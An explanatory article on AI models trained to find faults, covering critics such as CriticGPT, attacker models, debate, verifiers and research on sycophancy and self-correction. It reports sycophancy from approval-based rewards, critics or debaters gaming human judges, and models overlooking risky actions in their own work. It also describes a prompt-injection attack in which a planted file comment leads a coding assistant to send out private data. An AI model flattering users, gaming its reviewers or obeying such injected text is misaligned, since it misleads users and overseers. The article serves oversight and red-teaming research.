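# AI models trained to find faults rather than to please users

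## What is a fault-finding model, and how does it differ from an ordinary assistant?

A fault-finding model is an AI language model trained with rewards for exposing errors or failures. Some of these models criticize another model's answer, some try to trick another model into misbehaving, and some argue against an opponent in front of a judge. Developers of ordinary assistants such as ChatGPT instead reward answers largely for winning people's approval. Both kinds usually start as a large neural network that has learned to predict the next word of a text. They differ in the later stages of training, where a numerical score, the reward, determines which outputs the training algorithm makes more likely.

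A fault-finding model has gone through many rounds of training in which finding a fault raised its score. An ordinary assistant will also list faults in an essay if asked, so the definition depends on how the model was trained rather than on the request.

### How approval becomes a reward

Developers usually train assistants with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, applied it to OpenAI's language model GPT-3. They hired 40 contractors, who first wrote examples of good answers for the model to imitate, then ranked several model-written answers to the same prompt. The researchers used these rankings to train a second network, the reward model, to predict which answer a person would prefer. In the last step, the assistant wrote new answers, the reward model scored them in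 place of the contractors, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusted the assistant to make high-scoring answers more likely.

The method worked well enough to become standard. The contractors preferred the answers of a small model trained this way to those of the original GPT-3, which was more than 100 times larger. But Ouyang and colleagues cautioned that they had fitted the model to the stated preferences of a specific group, mostly their own contractors and researchers.

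Many reward models rest on a simple formula, the Bradley-Terry model, which turns a difference between two scores into a probability. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two answers, then

P(people prefer A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Equal scores predict that people will split evenly between two answers, and a one-point lead for answer A predicts that they will choose it about 73% of the time. Training then pushes the assistant towards answers with high scores, with a penalty for moving too far from the model it started as.

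### How approval can turn into sycophancy

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user even when doing so makes its answers less accurate. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) credits Sharma and colleagues with the popular version of this definition, which is favoring answers that match the user's beliefs over truthful ones. Some researchers also count excessive praise or uncritical emotional support, even when the user has made no factual mistake.

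*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) explains how a reward based on approval can produce sycophancy. In its idealised account, training multiplies the starting probability of each answer by e^(βr), where r is the answer's score and β measures how strongly training favours high-scoring answers, then rescales the results to sum to one. Suppose a user believes something false, and the starting model agrees half the time and corrects the user half the time. If raters prefer the agreeing answer in 55% of comparisons, its score is about 0.2 higher. With that same slight preference, the trained model agrees 55% of the time when β is 1, 73% when β is 5, and 88% when β is 10.

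The same arithmetic reduces sycophancy wherever raters prefer the correction. To see how common each case is, Shapira and colleagues took questions in which the user pushed towards a wrong answer, generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting replies to each, and scored them with publicly available reward models. Agreement scored higher on average for roughly 30–40% of the questions. On those questions, agreement rose as the researchers sampled more replies and kept only the highest-scoring one; on the others, it fell.

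Raters' liking for flattery does not fully explain sycophancy. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) measured three collections of human preferences and found that the preferred answer was only modestly more agreeable than its rival, often in cases where the user was right. Approval is also rarely the whole reward. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company combines several signals, including whether answers are correct, safe and liked by users. In April 2025 it added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the signals for its GPT‑4o model, and the resulting model was noticeably more sycophantic. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes had together weakened the main signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

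### Critics, attackers, debaters and verifiers

Fault-finding models come in three main types. A critic takes a task and an answer and writes what is wrong with the answer. The standard example is CriticGPT, which McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues built at OpenAI to review computer code and described in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024). An attacker writes inputs meant to make another model break its rules or fail its task, as in OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026). A debater argues one side of a question against an opposing model. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed this scheme in *AI safety via debate* (2018).

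A verifier is closely related to a fault-finding model. It scores whether an answer is correct, with or without giving reasons, whereas an RLHF reward model predicts whether people will like the answer. The table compares the ordinary assistant with all four.

| Model | What it reads | What it writes | What earns reward | Who uses the output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant | A user's request | An answer | A high predicted rating from people, usually alongside other signals | The user |
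| Critic | A task and an answer | Objections, often tied to quoted passages | For CriticGPT, a high predicted ranking of the critique by human raters | People who rate or repair the answer |
| Attacker | A goal, a description of what it controls, and the target's responses | An input designed to cause a failure | The target breaks a rule or fails its task | Developers who want to find weaknesses and train against them |
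| Debater | A question and the opponent's statements | Short arguments for one side | The judge sides with it | The judge |
| Verifier | A task and an answer | A score or a verdict, sometimes with reasons | A verdict that matches the known result | People or software choosing between answers |

The model under attack is the defender. In OpenAI's set-up, it earns reward for resisting the attack and completing its original task, because a defender rewarded only for resisting could do well by refusing everything.

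### One line of Python in every role

McAleese and colleagues illustrate their method with a request for a Python function that makes a list of n lists. The original, correct answer used `[ [] for _ in range(n) ]`, which builds a new empty list n times. A contractor then planted a bug by replacing that line with `[ [] ] * n`, which is shorter and looks equivalent.

Multiplying the list is not equivalent, because it makes one empty list and n references to it. In *trouble with lists*, wehren (2005) answered a puzzled beginner by quoting the Python manual's demonstration, in which appending 3 to the first of three inner lists made this way puts a 3 in all of them. Python is behaving as designed. In *Shallow copy occurs when list multiplication is used to create nested lists*, D'Aprano (2021) explained to someone who had reported the behaviour as a bug that the operation "replicates references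 to the same item". But using it here is a mistake, because someone who asks for n lists almost certainly wants to fill them separately.

Suppose a user pastes the altered line into a chat and says it looks right. An agreeable assistant confirms this and perhaps compliments the concise code. It may even add, as evidence, that the function displays n empty lists when it runs, which is true. A well-trained assistant would point out the shared list instead. RLHF can produce that behaviour too, if the reward model scores the correction above the compliment.

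A **critic** quotes `[ [] ] * n` and attaches an objection to it. The contractor's own note on the planted bug is an example of a good objection: "This creates multiple references to the same list", followed by a warning that editing any element changes every list. The illustration also includes a much weaker critique, which quotes the function's first line and objects that the name `n_lists` is not very descriptive, a real but trivial fault called a nitpick.

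Two **debaters** would dispute whether the function does what the user asked. One could argue that, like the correct version, it returns a list of the right length in which every item is an empty list. The other would tell the judge to append something to the first list and look at the second. The first debater could reply that replacing an item, rather than appending to it, leaves the others alone. That is true, and it shows that the contractor's warning was a little too broad, but the function still doesn't work for a user who wants to append. In the format that Irving and colleagues proposed, the two models take turns making short statements up to a fixed limit, and a human judge then decides which of them gave the most true and useful information. The game is zero-sum, so one debater's gain is the other's loss.

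A **verifier** might return only a score, such as a 5% probability that the code is correct. McAleese and colleagues trained verifiers, which they called discriminators, on good and bad code to predict whether a contractor had tampered with a program. Scoring code and writing objections to it turned out to require somewhat different abilities. In the tenth of cases where the largest discriminator was most confidently wrong, critics, which write objections, still caught the planted bug about 54% of the time.

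Developers can also check code by running it, so the verdict doesn't depend on human opinion, but they still have to decide what to check. The faulty version would pass a test that compares the function's output with a list of n empty lists, but fail one that appends to one inner list and then inspects the others.

An **attacker** would try to divert the coding assistant rather than review the line. Suppose the assistant reads the user's project files before it answers, and the attacker controls a comment in one of them. The attacker earns reward if the comment diverts the assistant from the request, for example by getting it to send private data elsewhere. This technique is called prompt injection, which means planting instructions in text that a model reads in order to divert the model from what its user or developer wants. The assistant, as the defender, earns reward if it ignores the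 comment and still delivers n separate lists.

### Precision and recall

Two measures describe how good a fault-finder is: precision, the share of reported faults that are real, and recall, the share of real faults that it reports.

Suppose a critic says that the altered function's inner lists are one shared list, that the function's name is vague, and that the function crashes when n is zero. The last comment is a false alarm, because Python returns an empty list. Two of the three reported faults are real, so the critic's precision is two thirds, or one third if the comment about the name is dismissed as a nitpick. Precision figures therefore mean little unless the reader knows how the researchers treated nitpicks. McAleese and colleagues had their contractors answer separate questions about nitpicks and about "fake problems".

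Recall is harder to measure because nobody has a complete list of the faults in an ordinary piece of work. Planted bugs partly solve this problem. The contractor knows they are there, so researchers can at least count how often a critic reports them.

The two measures trade off against each other. A critic that objected to every line would miss very little but would be useless. McAleese and colleagues found that critiques with more claims were more likely to catch the bug, but also more likely to contain a spurious claim.

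### Fault-finders also have someone to satisfy

Critics are still shaped by human approval. CriticGPT and the versions of ChatGPT in the same study started from the same checkpoint (a saved state of a partly trained model), and CriticGPT also went through RLHF. Contractors ranked competing critiques from worst to best, a reward model learned to predict the rankings, and training pushed the critic towards high scores. The difference was that people were rating objections to an answer, and in most cases the rater had just planted a bug and knew where it was.

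That arrangement discourages one kind of flattery, since a critique that praises faulty code misses the bug the contractor is looking for, but other kinds remain possible. McAleese and colleagues warned that style affects which critique people prefer, and that contractors may struggle to check an obscure claim. A critic could in principle learn to sound thorough, much as an assistant can learn to sound supportive. Debate has a similar problem, because debaters are rewarded for winning the judge's decision, whether or not it is correct.

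Training an attacker model depends less on anyone's opinion. Each training scenario for GPT‑Red, for example, specifies what the attacker controls and what counts as a successful attack. The weak point is the definition of success, because if it includes the wrong things, the attacker will learn to produce them.

### Why people want the help

RLHF relies on people being able to tell a good answer from a bad one. They often can, since judging work tends to be quicker than producing it, but their judgement becomes less reliable as the work gets harder. The contractors who reviewed code for McAleese and colleagues reported a median of five years' Python experience and spent around fifty minutes on each critique, but they still missed many of the planted bugs. Irving and colleagues had pointed out in 2018 that direct human judgement can fail when a task is too complicated for the judge.

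Scalable oversight means methods that help people judge AI outputs they could not judge well unaided. Critics and debaters both serve this purpose. Someone unfamiliar with the shared-list problem might read `[ [] ] * n` several times without suspecting a bug, but once a critic has quoted the line and described the effect, they can confirm it with one small experiment. Attackers contribute more indirectly, by finding failures that developers can study and train against.

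It is an open question how much fault-finding models can help people evaluate work. *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024), OpenAI's announcement of CriticGPT, concedes that some tasks may be too complex for even an expert with a model's help to evaluate correctly.

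## Is finding a fault easier than avoiding one?

The use of critics rests on the assumption that finding a fault in an answer takes less work than producing an answer without one. In the shared-list example, the programmer has to write code that works for everything the user might do with the lists, while a reviewer needs only one test to show that the line is faulty.

### What the assumption claims

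In *Can Language Models Falsify?*, Sinha, Goel and colleagues (2025) treat an answer as a claim that the statement P(x) is true for every input x that meets the conditions H. A counterexample is an input x* that meets H but makes P false. One counterexample defeats the claim, however many other inputs the answer handles correctly.

A logic puzzle called 3-SAT gives the clearest example of a fault being easier to find than to avoid. The solver has to set each variable to true or false so that all of the puzzle's short clauses are true. Thirty variables allow more than a billion settings, but a critic given a failed setting only has to read the clauses until it finds a false one.

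Training AI models to find faults relies on the assumption that finding a valid objection is easier than producing a correct answer. For a critic to help a person, checking the objection must also be easier than judging the answer unaided. Neither is logically guaranteed. One counterexample is enough to refute an answer, but finding it may take a long search. If the answer is correct, no counterexample exists, and when a search has found nothing, it is hard to tell whether to continue.

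Producing an answer can also be easier than checking one. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) points out that generating an answer gets easier as the number of correct answers grows, because a solver needs only one of them. A checker may have to decide whether a borderline answer is right.

### Generating, discriminating and criticising

*Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022) was an early attempt by OpenAI researchers to measure these differences. They trained language models to summarise one aspect of a passage, such as the setting of a story, and to criticise such summaries. Each model learned both tasks from human-written examples, so it could draw on the same knowledge when criticising as when summarising. In one example, a summary places a story in a medieval kingdom, and the critique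 is that the story is set in a video game.

Human raters who saw up to eight of the model's critiques found about 50% more faults than raters working alone. The raters might have accepted some bad objections too readily, so the researchers also asked people to write summaries with a deliberate, well-hidden flaw. Raters found the planted flaw 45% of the time with the model's help and 27% without it.

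Saunders and colleagues then compared three abilities: generating an answer, discriminating (telling whether an answer contains flaws) and criticising (saying what the flaw is). To put them on one scale, they had the model write two answers to the same question and measured how good the chosen answer was under three ways of choosing:

- **Generating:** take either answer, which gives the model's average quality.
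- **Discriminating:** take the answer that the model itself rates as less likely to contain flaws.
- **Criticising:** have the model criticise both answers, and take the one with the less serious valid fault. A person decides whether each critique is valid, or a program does so for puzzles with known solutions.

Answers chosen by discrimination or by criticism were better than the model's average answer, except on tasks the model couldn't do at all. The models could therefore recognise some of their own poor answers, as the assumption predicts. Larger models also wrote more helpful critiques of their own summaries, even though those summaries were harder to fault.

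On summaries and 3-SAT, the models were better at recognising that an answer was bad than at naming a valid fault in it. On addition and a reading-comprehension test, they were better at naming faults. For summaries, the gap stayed about the same size in larger models. Saunders and colleagues took this to suggest that even large models have relevant knowledge that they do not express as critiques. The comparison slightly favours criticism, because a model could guess at a fault and have a person or program confirm it, but had no such help when judging whether an answer was bad.

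### A reviewer with a small budget

A more recent OpenAI study, *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025), treated the assumption as a question of effort. The researchers worked with Codex, a coding system that both writes and reviews programs, and measured effort in tokens, the short pieces of text that a model generates, including when it reasons. They argued that writing a correct change to a large program can require a broad search, whereas a reviewer can form a specific suspicion and test it.

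The experiment used bugs that an earlier reviewer model had reported and people had confirmed. It measured how many of these bugs a new reviewer also reported at different token budgets. The new reviewer caught a large share of the serious bugs with a small fraction of the tokens that the author model had used. Larger budgets mostly reduced false alarms.

The result was weaker for code that Codex had written, where recall fell faster as the budget shrank than it did for code written by people. Trębacz and colleagues suggest that model-written code may be harder to verify. It is also possible that the author and reviewer share blind spots because they are the same underlying model, and the experiment can't separate the two explanations. Trębacz and colleagues report that in everyday use the reviewer has so far remained similarly effective on both kinds of code.

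The test set also contained only known faults, so if the reviewer used its extra budget to find a new bug, the experiment could not show whether the finding was right. Because an earlier reviewer model had reported these bugs first, the set probably over-represents faults that such models find easily. The study therefore supports a narrow version of the assumption, that known kinds of bugs are easy to find again.

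Checking an objection can also take a lot of work. In a talk with the same title, Trębacz (2025) described dismissing comments on her own old code, then finding after an hour of investigation that Codex was right. OpenAI had also hired experienced engineers to assess the reviewer's comments, and she said they found it very hard to judge comments on code they did not maintain.

### When the counterexample is hard to find

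Sinha and colleagues found a case in which showing that a program was wrong looked much harder than writing a correct one. They collected 324 incorrect programs from Codeforces, a site that runs programming contests. A model received the contest problem and a wrong program, and had to write code that printed an input on which the program failed. The researchers ran a correct program on the same input to check whether its output differed from the wrong program's.

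The best model tested, OpenAI's o3-mini, found counterexamples for fewer than 9% of the programs. Judging by its contest rating, it could have solved about 48% of the same problems from scratch. Seeing a correct solution raised the model's success rate only from 8.6% to 9.3%.

The comparison is uneven, though. The 48% is an estimate from ratings, and Sinha and colleagues chose well-hidden faults. They favoured programs that had passed many of the contest's tests before failing, and removed those that randomly generated inputs could break. The models also date from early 2025 or before, so the percentages are a poor guide to current systems. Still, the experiment shows that models can sometimes solve a problem more easily than they can refute a subtly wrong solution to it.

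*Hard2Verify* (2025) found that three models were better at judging steps in difficult mathematics than at writing correct ones. The models wrote solutions and then judged each step of their own work, while human annotators judged the same steps. Each model agreed with the annotators on a larger share of steps than it had got right. A model that approved every step would have agreed with them only on the correct steps, so each model must have rejected more wrong steps than right ones.

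### Models reviewing their own work

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, asked why a model that can correct an answer doesn't give the correct one in the first place. They had models of the time answer a question, review their answer, and then answer again, with no outside information about whether the first answer was right.

Accuracy fell after review. On a set of school maths problems, GPT-4's score fell from 95.5% to 91.5% after one round and 89.0% after two. On a test of common sense, GPT-3.5's score fell from 75.8% to 38.1% after one round.

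Some earlier researchers had reported gains from self-correction, but they had used the known answers to stop the review as soon as the model was right, so it could never replace a correct answer with a wrong one. When Huang and colleagues did the same with GPT-4, its score on the maths problems rose to 97.5%. Without this help, GPT-3.5 changed right answers to wrong ones on these problems more often than the reverse, because it was poor at judging which answers needed correcting.

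Different review instructions did not solve the problem. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) warns that detailed prompts asking for explanations and proposed fixes can make a model more likely to report errors in correct code.

Later work separated not knowing about an error from failing to act on that knowledge. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, placed the same mistake either in the user's message or at the start of the model's own reply, then let the model continue. When the user wrote that 1 + 1 is 3, for example, a model corrected the sum. When the same sentence stood in its own reply, it left the error alone. Tsui defined the blind spot as

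1 − (accuracy after the error in the model's reply ÷ accuracy after the error in the user's message)

If a model recovers from 80% of errors in the user's message but only 28% of the same errors in its own reply, its blind spot is 65%, because the second rate is 65% lower than the first. The average blind spot across 14 models was 64.5%.

The models were often able to correct the error. Adding "Wait" after the mistake reduced the blind spot by 89.3% on average. Tsui traced the problem to training data, since ordinary example conversations rarely show the assistant noticing and fixing its own error. Training one small model on 5,306 examples that included such corrections reduced its blind spot by 76%.

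The 64.5% figure applies to mistakes that Tsui inserted, so it does not show how often models overlook their own errors in normal use. When Tsui took mistakes that models had made themselves and presented them as the user's, the models caught only 4.3–10.8%. They could therefore have corrected at least that share of their errors. They may have lacked the knowledge to correct the rest, in which case moving the error to another part of the conversation would not help.

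Where the work appears in a conversation also affects safety checks. Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, found that models failed to report risky actions or incorrect code more often when the work appeared in their own earlier turn than when a user presented it.

Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, had small or even negative blind spots in Tsui's tests, but a separate self-review may not improve their answers. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) tested 37 models as solvers and verifiers in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*. They measured a verifier's value as the accuracy of the answers it accepted minus the accuracy of all answers. This gain was close to zero when strong reasoning models checked their own work.

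Lu and colleagues suspected that these models had already done most of their checking while solving the problem. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96% of the Qwen3 family's outputs and only 1–2% of those from two older families. But reasoning training had also made the Qwen models they examined more likely to accept their own wrong answers.

### Why a second model may miss the same fault

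Using a different model as the reviewer helps only if it makes different mistakes, and only as much as they differ. Suppose an author model answers 100 yes-or-no questions and gets 90 right. A reviewer that also gets 90 right flags every answer it disagrees with. If their errors are independent, the reviewer will be wrong on about one of the author's ten mistakes and will flag the other nine. If they share six mistakes, the reviewer will flag only four, even though it still gets 90 right.

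| Mistakes both models make | Author's mistakes flagged | Correct answers flagged | Error rate among unflagged answers | Agreement beyond chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (independent errors) | 9 of 10 | 9 | 1.2% | 0 |
| 6 | 4 of 10 | 4 | 6.5% | 0.56 |
| 10 (identical errors) | 0 of 10 | 0 | 10% | 1 |

Without a reviewer, someone using the author's answers would get a wrong one 10% of the time. If they used only the answers that an independent reviewer left unflagged, the error rate would fall to 1.2%, but it would fall only to 6.5% if the reviewer shared six mistakes with the author.

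The last column uses a measure that Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, took as their starting point. Two independent models that are each 90% accurate will both be right or both be wrong on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of questions. The measure is

(observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

In the middle row, the models agree on 92 questions, which gives (0.92 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.56. Goel and colleagues extended this measure to account for which wrong option each model chose and the probability it gave each option.

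One study measured how similar the mistakes of 130 models were on two multiple-choice tests, adjusting for chance. Among models of similar accuracy from different developers, the more accurate ones made more similar mistakes. If that pattern continues, a second opinion could become less useful as models improve.

In another experiment, nine models judged whether free-text answers were correct, without seeing the solutions. All nine gave higher marks to models that resembled them, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. For instance, a large Qwen model marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers as correct and 67% of a Llama model's, although the Llama model had scored higher on the multiple-choice version (51% against 41%). These are correlations, so they do not prove that similarity caused the higher marks.

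One response is to choose a reviewer from another developer. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models from the same developer shared more errors, and Lu and colleagues found that checking worked best when the solver and verifier came from different families. But *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that judges' errors were about as correlated across providers as within the same provider. It tested judges on which of two responses people prefer, whereas Lu and colleagues used problems with known solutions, and this may explain some of the disagreement.

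*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that language models and a separate class of automated judge tended to make the same errors. The cause could be shared training, unstated marking conventions or disagreement among the human raters. Developers therefore can't assume that a reviewer from another company makes errors independently of the model it reviews. They need to measure how much the two models' errors overlap on work with known answers.

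### Where the assumption holds

The best evidence that finding a fault is easier than avoiding one comes from logic and mathematics. Lu and colleagues found that verification helped most on Sudoku, 3-SAT, and school and competition maths. Solving a Sudoku can take a long search, but a reviewer can show that a completed grid is wrong by pointing to a repeated number.

Checking helped less on questions of common sense, social science and specialist science, where a verifier needs much the same knowledge as the solver. A model that has learned the wrong date for an event will probably approve that date in someone else's answer. But *The Future of Facts* (2026) reports that, in experiments with invented facts, models verified facts better than they generated them, though only within a certain range of exposure to those facts during training.

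Faults in code can be easy or hard to find. A single short test exposes the shared-list bug. The contest programs that Sinha and colleagues selected had typically passed more than a dozen tests before failing, and showing that one of them was wrong could require an unusual input. In both cases, a model that can run the code can easily check a proposed counterexample, but it may still fail to find one.

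The assumption that finding a fault is easier than avoiding one is weakest for open-ended questions. Saunders and colleagues gave the example of how to solve climate change. To judge a proposed answer, a critic may have to settle complex economic questions, which may depend on predictions about the effects of climate change.

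## How did OpenAI train CriticGPT to criticise code?

OpenAI built CriticGPT to help the contractors who rated ChatGPT's answers for RLHF. In its June 2024 announcement, OpenAI said that ChatGPT's mistakes were becoming subtler as the model improved, which made them harder for contractors to spot. Two years earlier, Saunders and colleagues had trained critics to imitate human-written critiques. McAleese and colleagues instead trained CriticGPT with RLHF, using a larger model and programming requests from ChatGPT's training data.

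OpenAI's researchers chose code partly because people can usually check whether a reported bug is real. They also chose it because people already used language models to write a lot of code, and a bug in that code could compromise a working system.

### Planting the bugs

To collect data, the researchers took ChatGPT answers in which at least half the lines were Python and kept only the largest block of code from each. A contractor then inserted a subtle bug into the code, which McAleese and colleagues called tampering, and described the bug as if they had found it while reviewing someone else's work.

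The contractor also had to check that the bug was hard to find. They ran an existing critic on the altered code three times, and if it caught the bug every time, they were supposed to plant a trickier one. This test was fairly easy to pass, since a critic with an 80% chance of catching a bug on each attempt would miss it at least once in three attempts about half the time. The researchers did not strictly enforce the rule, but they found that it made the bugs noticeably harder to spot, both for critics and for themselves.

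Contractors tested many of the bugs against ChatGPT and many others against an early version of CriticGPT. OpenAI replaced the critic used for these tests twice during the months of data collection, so the bugs remained somewhat difficult as the critic improved.

The training data also included unaltered answers. McAleese and colleagues say the large majority of the data was tampered code, but the text lengths they report imply a more even split of roughly 7,300 tampered answers and 5,700 unaltered ones.

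### Ranking the critiques

The contractor who had planted a bug then compared four critiques of the altered code. Models had written three of them, and the fourth, the "gold critique", was the contractor's own description of the bug. The contractor scored each critique from 1 to 7 on several questions:

- whether it pointed out the planted bug
- whether it missed any other clear and severe problem
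- whether it contained a nitpick
- whether it contained a fake problem
- how concise it was
- how good it was overall, compared with the other three

The separate questions were needed because a critique can be good in one respect and bad in another. One might correctly describe a serious bug but also make a false claim, while another might make two accurate but trivial remarks. OpenAI told contractors to favour critiques that were accurate, comprehensive, concise and free of nitpicks. It used only their overall judgement to train the critic.

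Contractors tended to give their own critiques higher scores than other contractors did when re-rating them, although they occasionally judged a model's critique more helpful than their own.

### Why the planted bugs mattered

A planted bug gives the contractor comparing critiques at least one known fault to look for in each of them. Without one, the contractor has to work out what is wrong with the code while judging what other people or models have said about it, and may not notice that all four critiques missed something important. Many ordinary answers also contain no serious bug, so comparing critiques of them teaches a model little about finding one.

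The rates at which contractors agreed with each other support this reasoning. They agreed more about whether a critique had caught the known bug than about whether it was comprehensive or contained nitpicks. When two contractors compared the same pair of critiques of ordinary low-rated code, they often disagreed about which was better. They agreed significantly more often when the code had a planted bug and came with a description of it.

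McAleese and colleagues also trained some critics only on comparisons between critiques of unaltered code. These critics did much worse, both on planted bugs and on ChatGPT's own bugs. The researchers suspected that inconsistent rankings had made the reward model worse. This result is less secure than the paper's main findings because GPT-4 did all the grading instead of people.

Code with a planted bug may also contain other bugs, as in the paper's illustration of the shared-list bug. The function `reverse_list`, which appears below the one the contractor altered, returns `input_list[:-1:]` as printed. That expression drops the last item and leaves the others in their original order, so the function doesn't reverse anything. A critique that reported only this bug would be right and useful, but would miss the planted one. It would still get some credit on the question about other severe problems,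 provided that the contractor noticed the bug too.

### From rankings to a critic

The researchers trained the reward model on the overall rankings from all their critique comparisons, plus as much of ChatGPT's ordinary rating data as their computing budget allowed.

OpenAI then optimised the critic with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a reinforcement-learning algorithm that makes high-scoring outputs more likely while limiting how much the model changes in each update. In this stage, the critic received only requests for critiques.

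This training made the critic more cautious, so it made fewer claims than ChatGPT, and a larger share of them were correct. On naturally occurring bugs, however, its critiques could be less comprehensive than ChatGPT's. McAleese and colleagues attributed this to the critic's caution and to its training having used less computing power. To separate the two effects, they trained a version of ChatGPT with a similar amount of computing power, and CriticGPT beat that version on both precision and recall.

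CriticGPT also adapted to the kinds of bugs that contractors tended to insert. It learned not to report many types of error that were rare among those bugs, so some of its omissions were a side effect of the training data.

### Force Sampling Beam Search

To get longer critiques without retraining the model, McAleese and colleagues added a search procedure called Force Sampling Beam Search (FSBS). A CriticGPT critique consists of highlights, which are passages quoted from the answer, each followed by a comment. FSBS forces the critic to keep adding highlights and uses the reward model to decide which critiques are worth continuing:

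1. Insert the marker that opens a quotation, so that the critic has to quote part of the answer and comment on it. Generate four critiques this way.
2. Score all four with the reward model and keep the best two.
3. Remove the ending from each of those two, insert the marker again, and generate four continuations of each.
4. Repeat until there have been four rounds in total.

The first round produces 4 critiques and the other three produce 8 each, which makes 28. The procedure then chooses among all 28, including the short ones from the first round, by finding the highest value of

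`rm_score + LENGTH_MODIFIER × num_highlights`

Here `rm_score` is the reward model's score, `num_highlights` is the number of quoted passages, and `LENGTH_MODIFIER` is a bonus for each passage. Raising the bonus favours longer critiques, but a long critique is still selected only if its reward model score is reasonable.

Suppose the search has produced three critiques of the code in the illustration. Critique A reports only the shared list. Critique B also reports the faulty `reverse_list` and a vague function name. Critique C contains everything in B, plus a complaint about missing documentation and a false claim that the code crashes when n is zero.

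| Critique | Highlights | `rm_score` | Total with modifier 0.1 | Total with modifier 0.3 | Total with modifier 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 2.0 | **2.1** | 2.3 | 2.6 |
| B | 3 | 1.6 | 1.9 | **2.5** | 3.4 |
| C | 5 | 0.6 | 1.1 | 2.1 | **3.6** |

With a modifier of 0.1, the search chooses A, which contains no mistakes but misses a real bug. Between 0.2 and 0.5, it chooses B, which catches both bugs but includes one nitpick. At 0.6, it chooses C, which finds no more bugs than B and adds a false alarm.

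McAleese and colleagues tried four settings, which produced critiques with an average of two, three, four and five highlights. They used the four-highlight setting for most of their results, and "CriticGPT" normally refers to that version. Across the settings, more comprehensive critiques contained more spurious claims. The researchers did not know which balance would be best for RLHF, because finding out would have required collecting separate ratings and training a separate assistant for each setting, which was too expensive.

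The search could not replace the critic's training. When the researchers applied it to ordinary ChatGPT, using the same reward model to choose among the critiques, ChatGPT's critiques became more comprehensive but were less precise than CriticGPT's.

### Results on planted bugs

To compare the critics with people, the researchers asked contractors from the same pool to review code and write their own critiques. The reviewers could run the code and consult reference manuals. Other contractors then compared four critiques of the same code at a time, none of them their own. They had a description of the known bug but did not know who or what had written each critique.

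On code with planted bugs, the contractors preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones more than 80% of the time. CriticGPT also caught many more of the bugs. McAleese and colleagues claimed that these contractors were typical of the people who rated ChatGPT's answers, but did not claim that CriticGPT could beat the best human reviewers.

After reading some of the human critiques, the researchers attributed most of the gap to three causes. The most important was that people working alone made fewer comments. They also sometimes lacked the necessary knowledge, for example of a particular Python library, and some bugs were very hard to find.

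Ordinary ChatGPT, when prompted for a critique, also caught more planted bugs than the human reviewers did. So part of CriticGPT's advantage over people came from the underlying model, and the special training and search can account only for its improvement over ChatGPT.

To estimate the effect of reinforcement learning alone, the researchers trained critics of several sizes from the GPT-4 family. At each size, the trained critic missed fewer planted bugs than ChatGPT did. Larger models also missed fewer, and by extending that trend the researchers estimated that ChatGPT would need about 30 times more pre-training compute (the computation spent learning to predict text before any later training) to match CriticGPT used without FSBS. They called this extrapolation naive, and it applies only to planted bugs, the kind CriticGPT was trained on.

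### What the critiques looked like

In one published example, ChatGPT wrote a function that should open files only inside a directory called `/safedir`. The code checked whether the requested path started with `/safedir`. CriticGPT wrote that a user could get past this check with a similarly named directory, which is true because `/safedir-private` also starts with `/safedir`. It also flagged symbolic links, which are files that point to another location. Its suggested fix, comparing the paths directory by directory, would block the similarly named directory but would not by itself block a link inside `/safedir` that led somewhere else.

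The rest of the critique was weaker. CriticGPT objected that the function opened files only for reading, although the user had not asked to write to them, and suggested that this might create vulnerabilities. McAleese and colleagues used the example to show that the model could catch a real security problem and exaggerate others in the same critique. In another example, they noted that at least one of CriticGPT's comments on human-written encryption code described a nonexistent bug.

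### Natural bugs and the two 63% figures

For a more realistic test, the researchers used mistakes that ChatGPT had made on its own. They took programming answers that a contractor had given a low score during routine rating, with a clear explanation of the problem. These bugs were less severe on average than the planted ones and easier for people to find. They are also an incomplete sample of natural bugs, since a person had already caught each one.

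CriticGPT's lead was smaller here, and accounts of it differ. The paper's abstract gives 63% as the rate at which contractors preferred model-written critiques to human ones. OpenAI used 63% in its announcement for the rate at which they preferred CriticGPT's critiques to ChatGPT's, and The Decoder, a technology news site, repeated that version. Both are correct, because the two comparisons happened to produce nearly the same number. The paper's appendix lists them together:

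| Comparison on natural bugs | Preference for the one named first | 69% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| CriticGPT and a person working alone | 62.8% | 60.5–65.1% |
| CriticGPT and ChatGPT | 62.7% | 59.6–65.8% |
| A person helped by CriticGPT and a person working alone | 60.4% | 58.0–62.8% |

The intervals look narrow partly because they are 69% intervals. The more usual 95% intervals would be about twice as wide but would still exclude an even split.

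Contractors preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones 63% of the time, probably because CriticGPT's were more comprehensive, although the human critiques contained far fewer nitpicks and invented problems. SiliconANGLE (2024) wrongly attributed this preference partly to CriticGPT producing fewer unhelpful nitpicks. OpenAI had given that reason for the preference over ChatGPT's critiques.

The similar percentages also suggest that contractors liked ChatGPT's and human critiques about equally on natural bugs, whereas they clearly preferred ChatGPT's on planted ones. That makes sense if people are relatively good at finding the kind of natural bugs in the test.

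### Answers that people had called flawless

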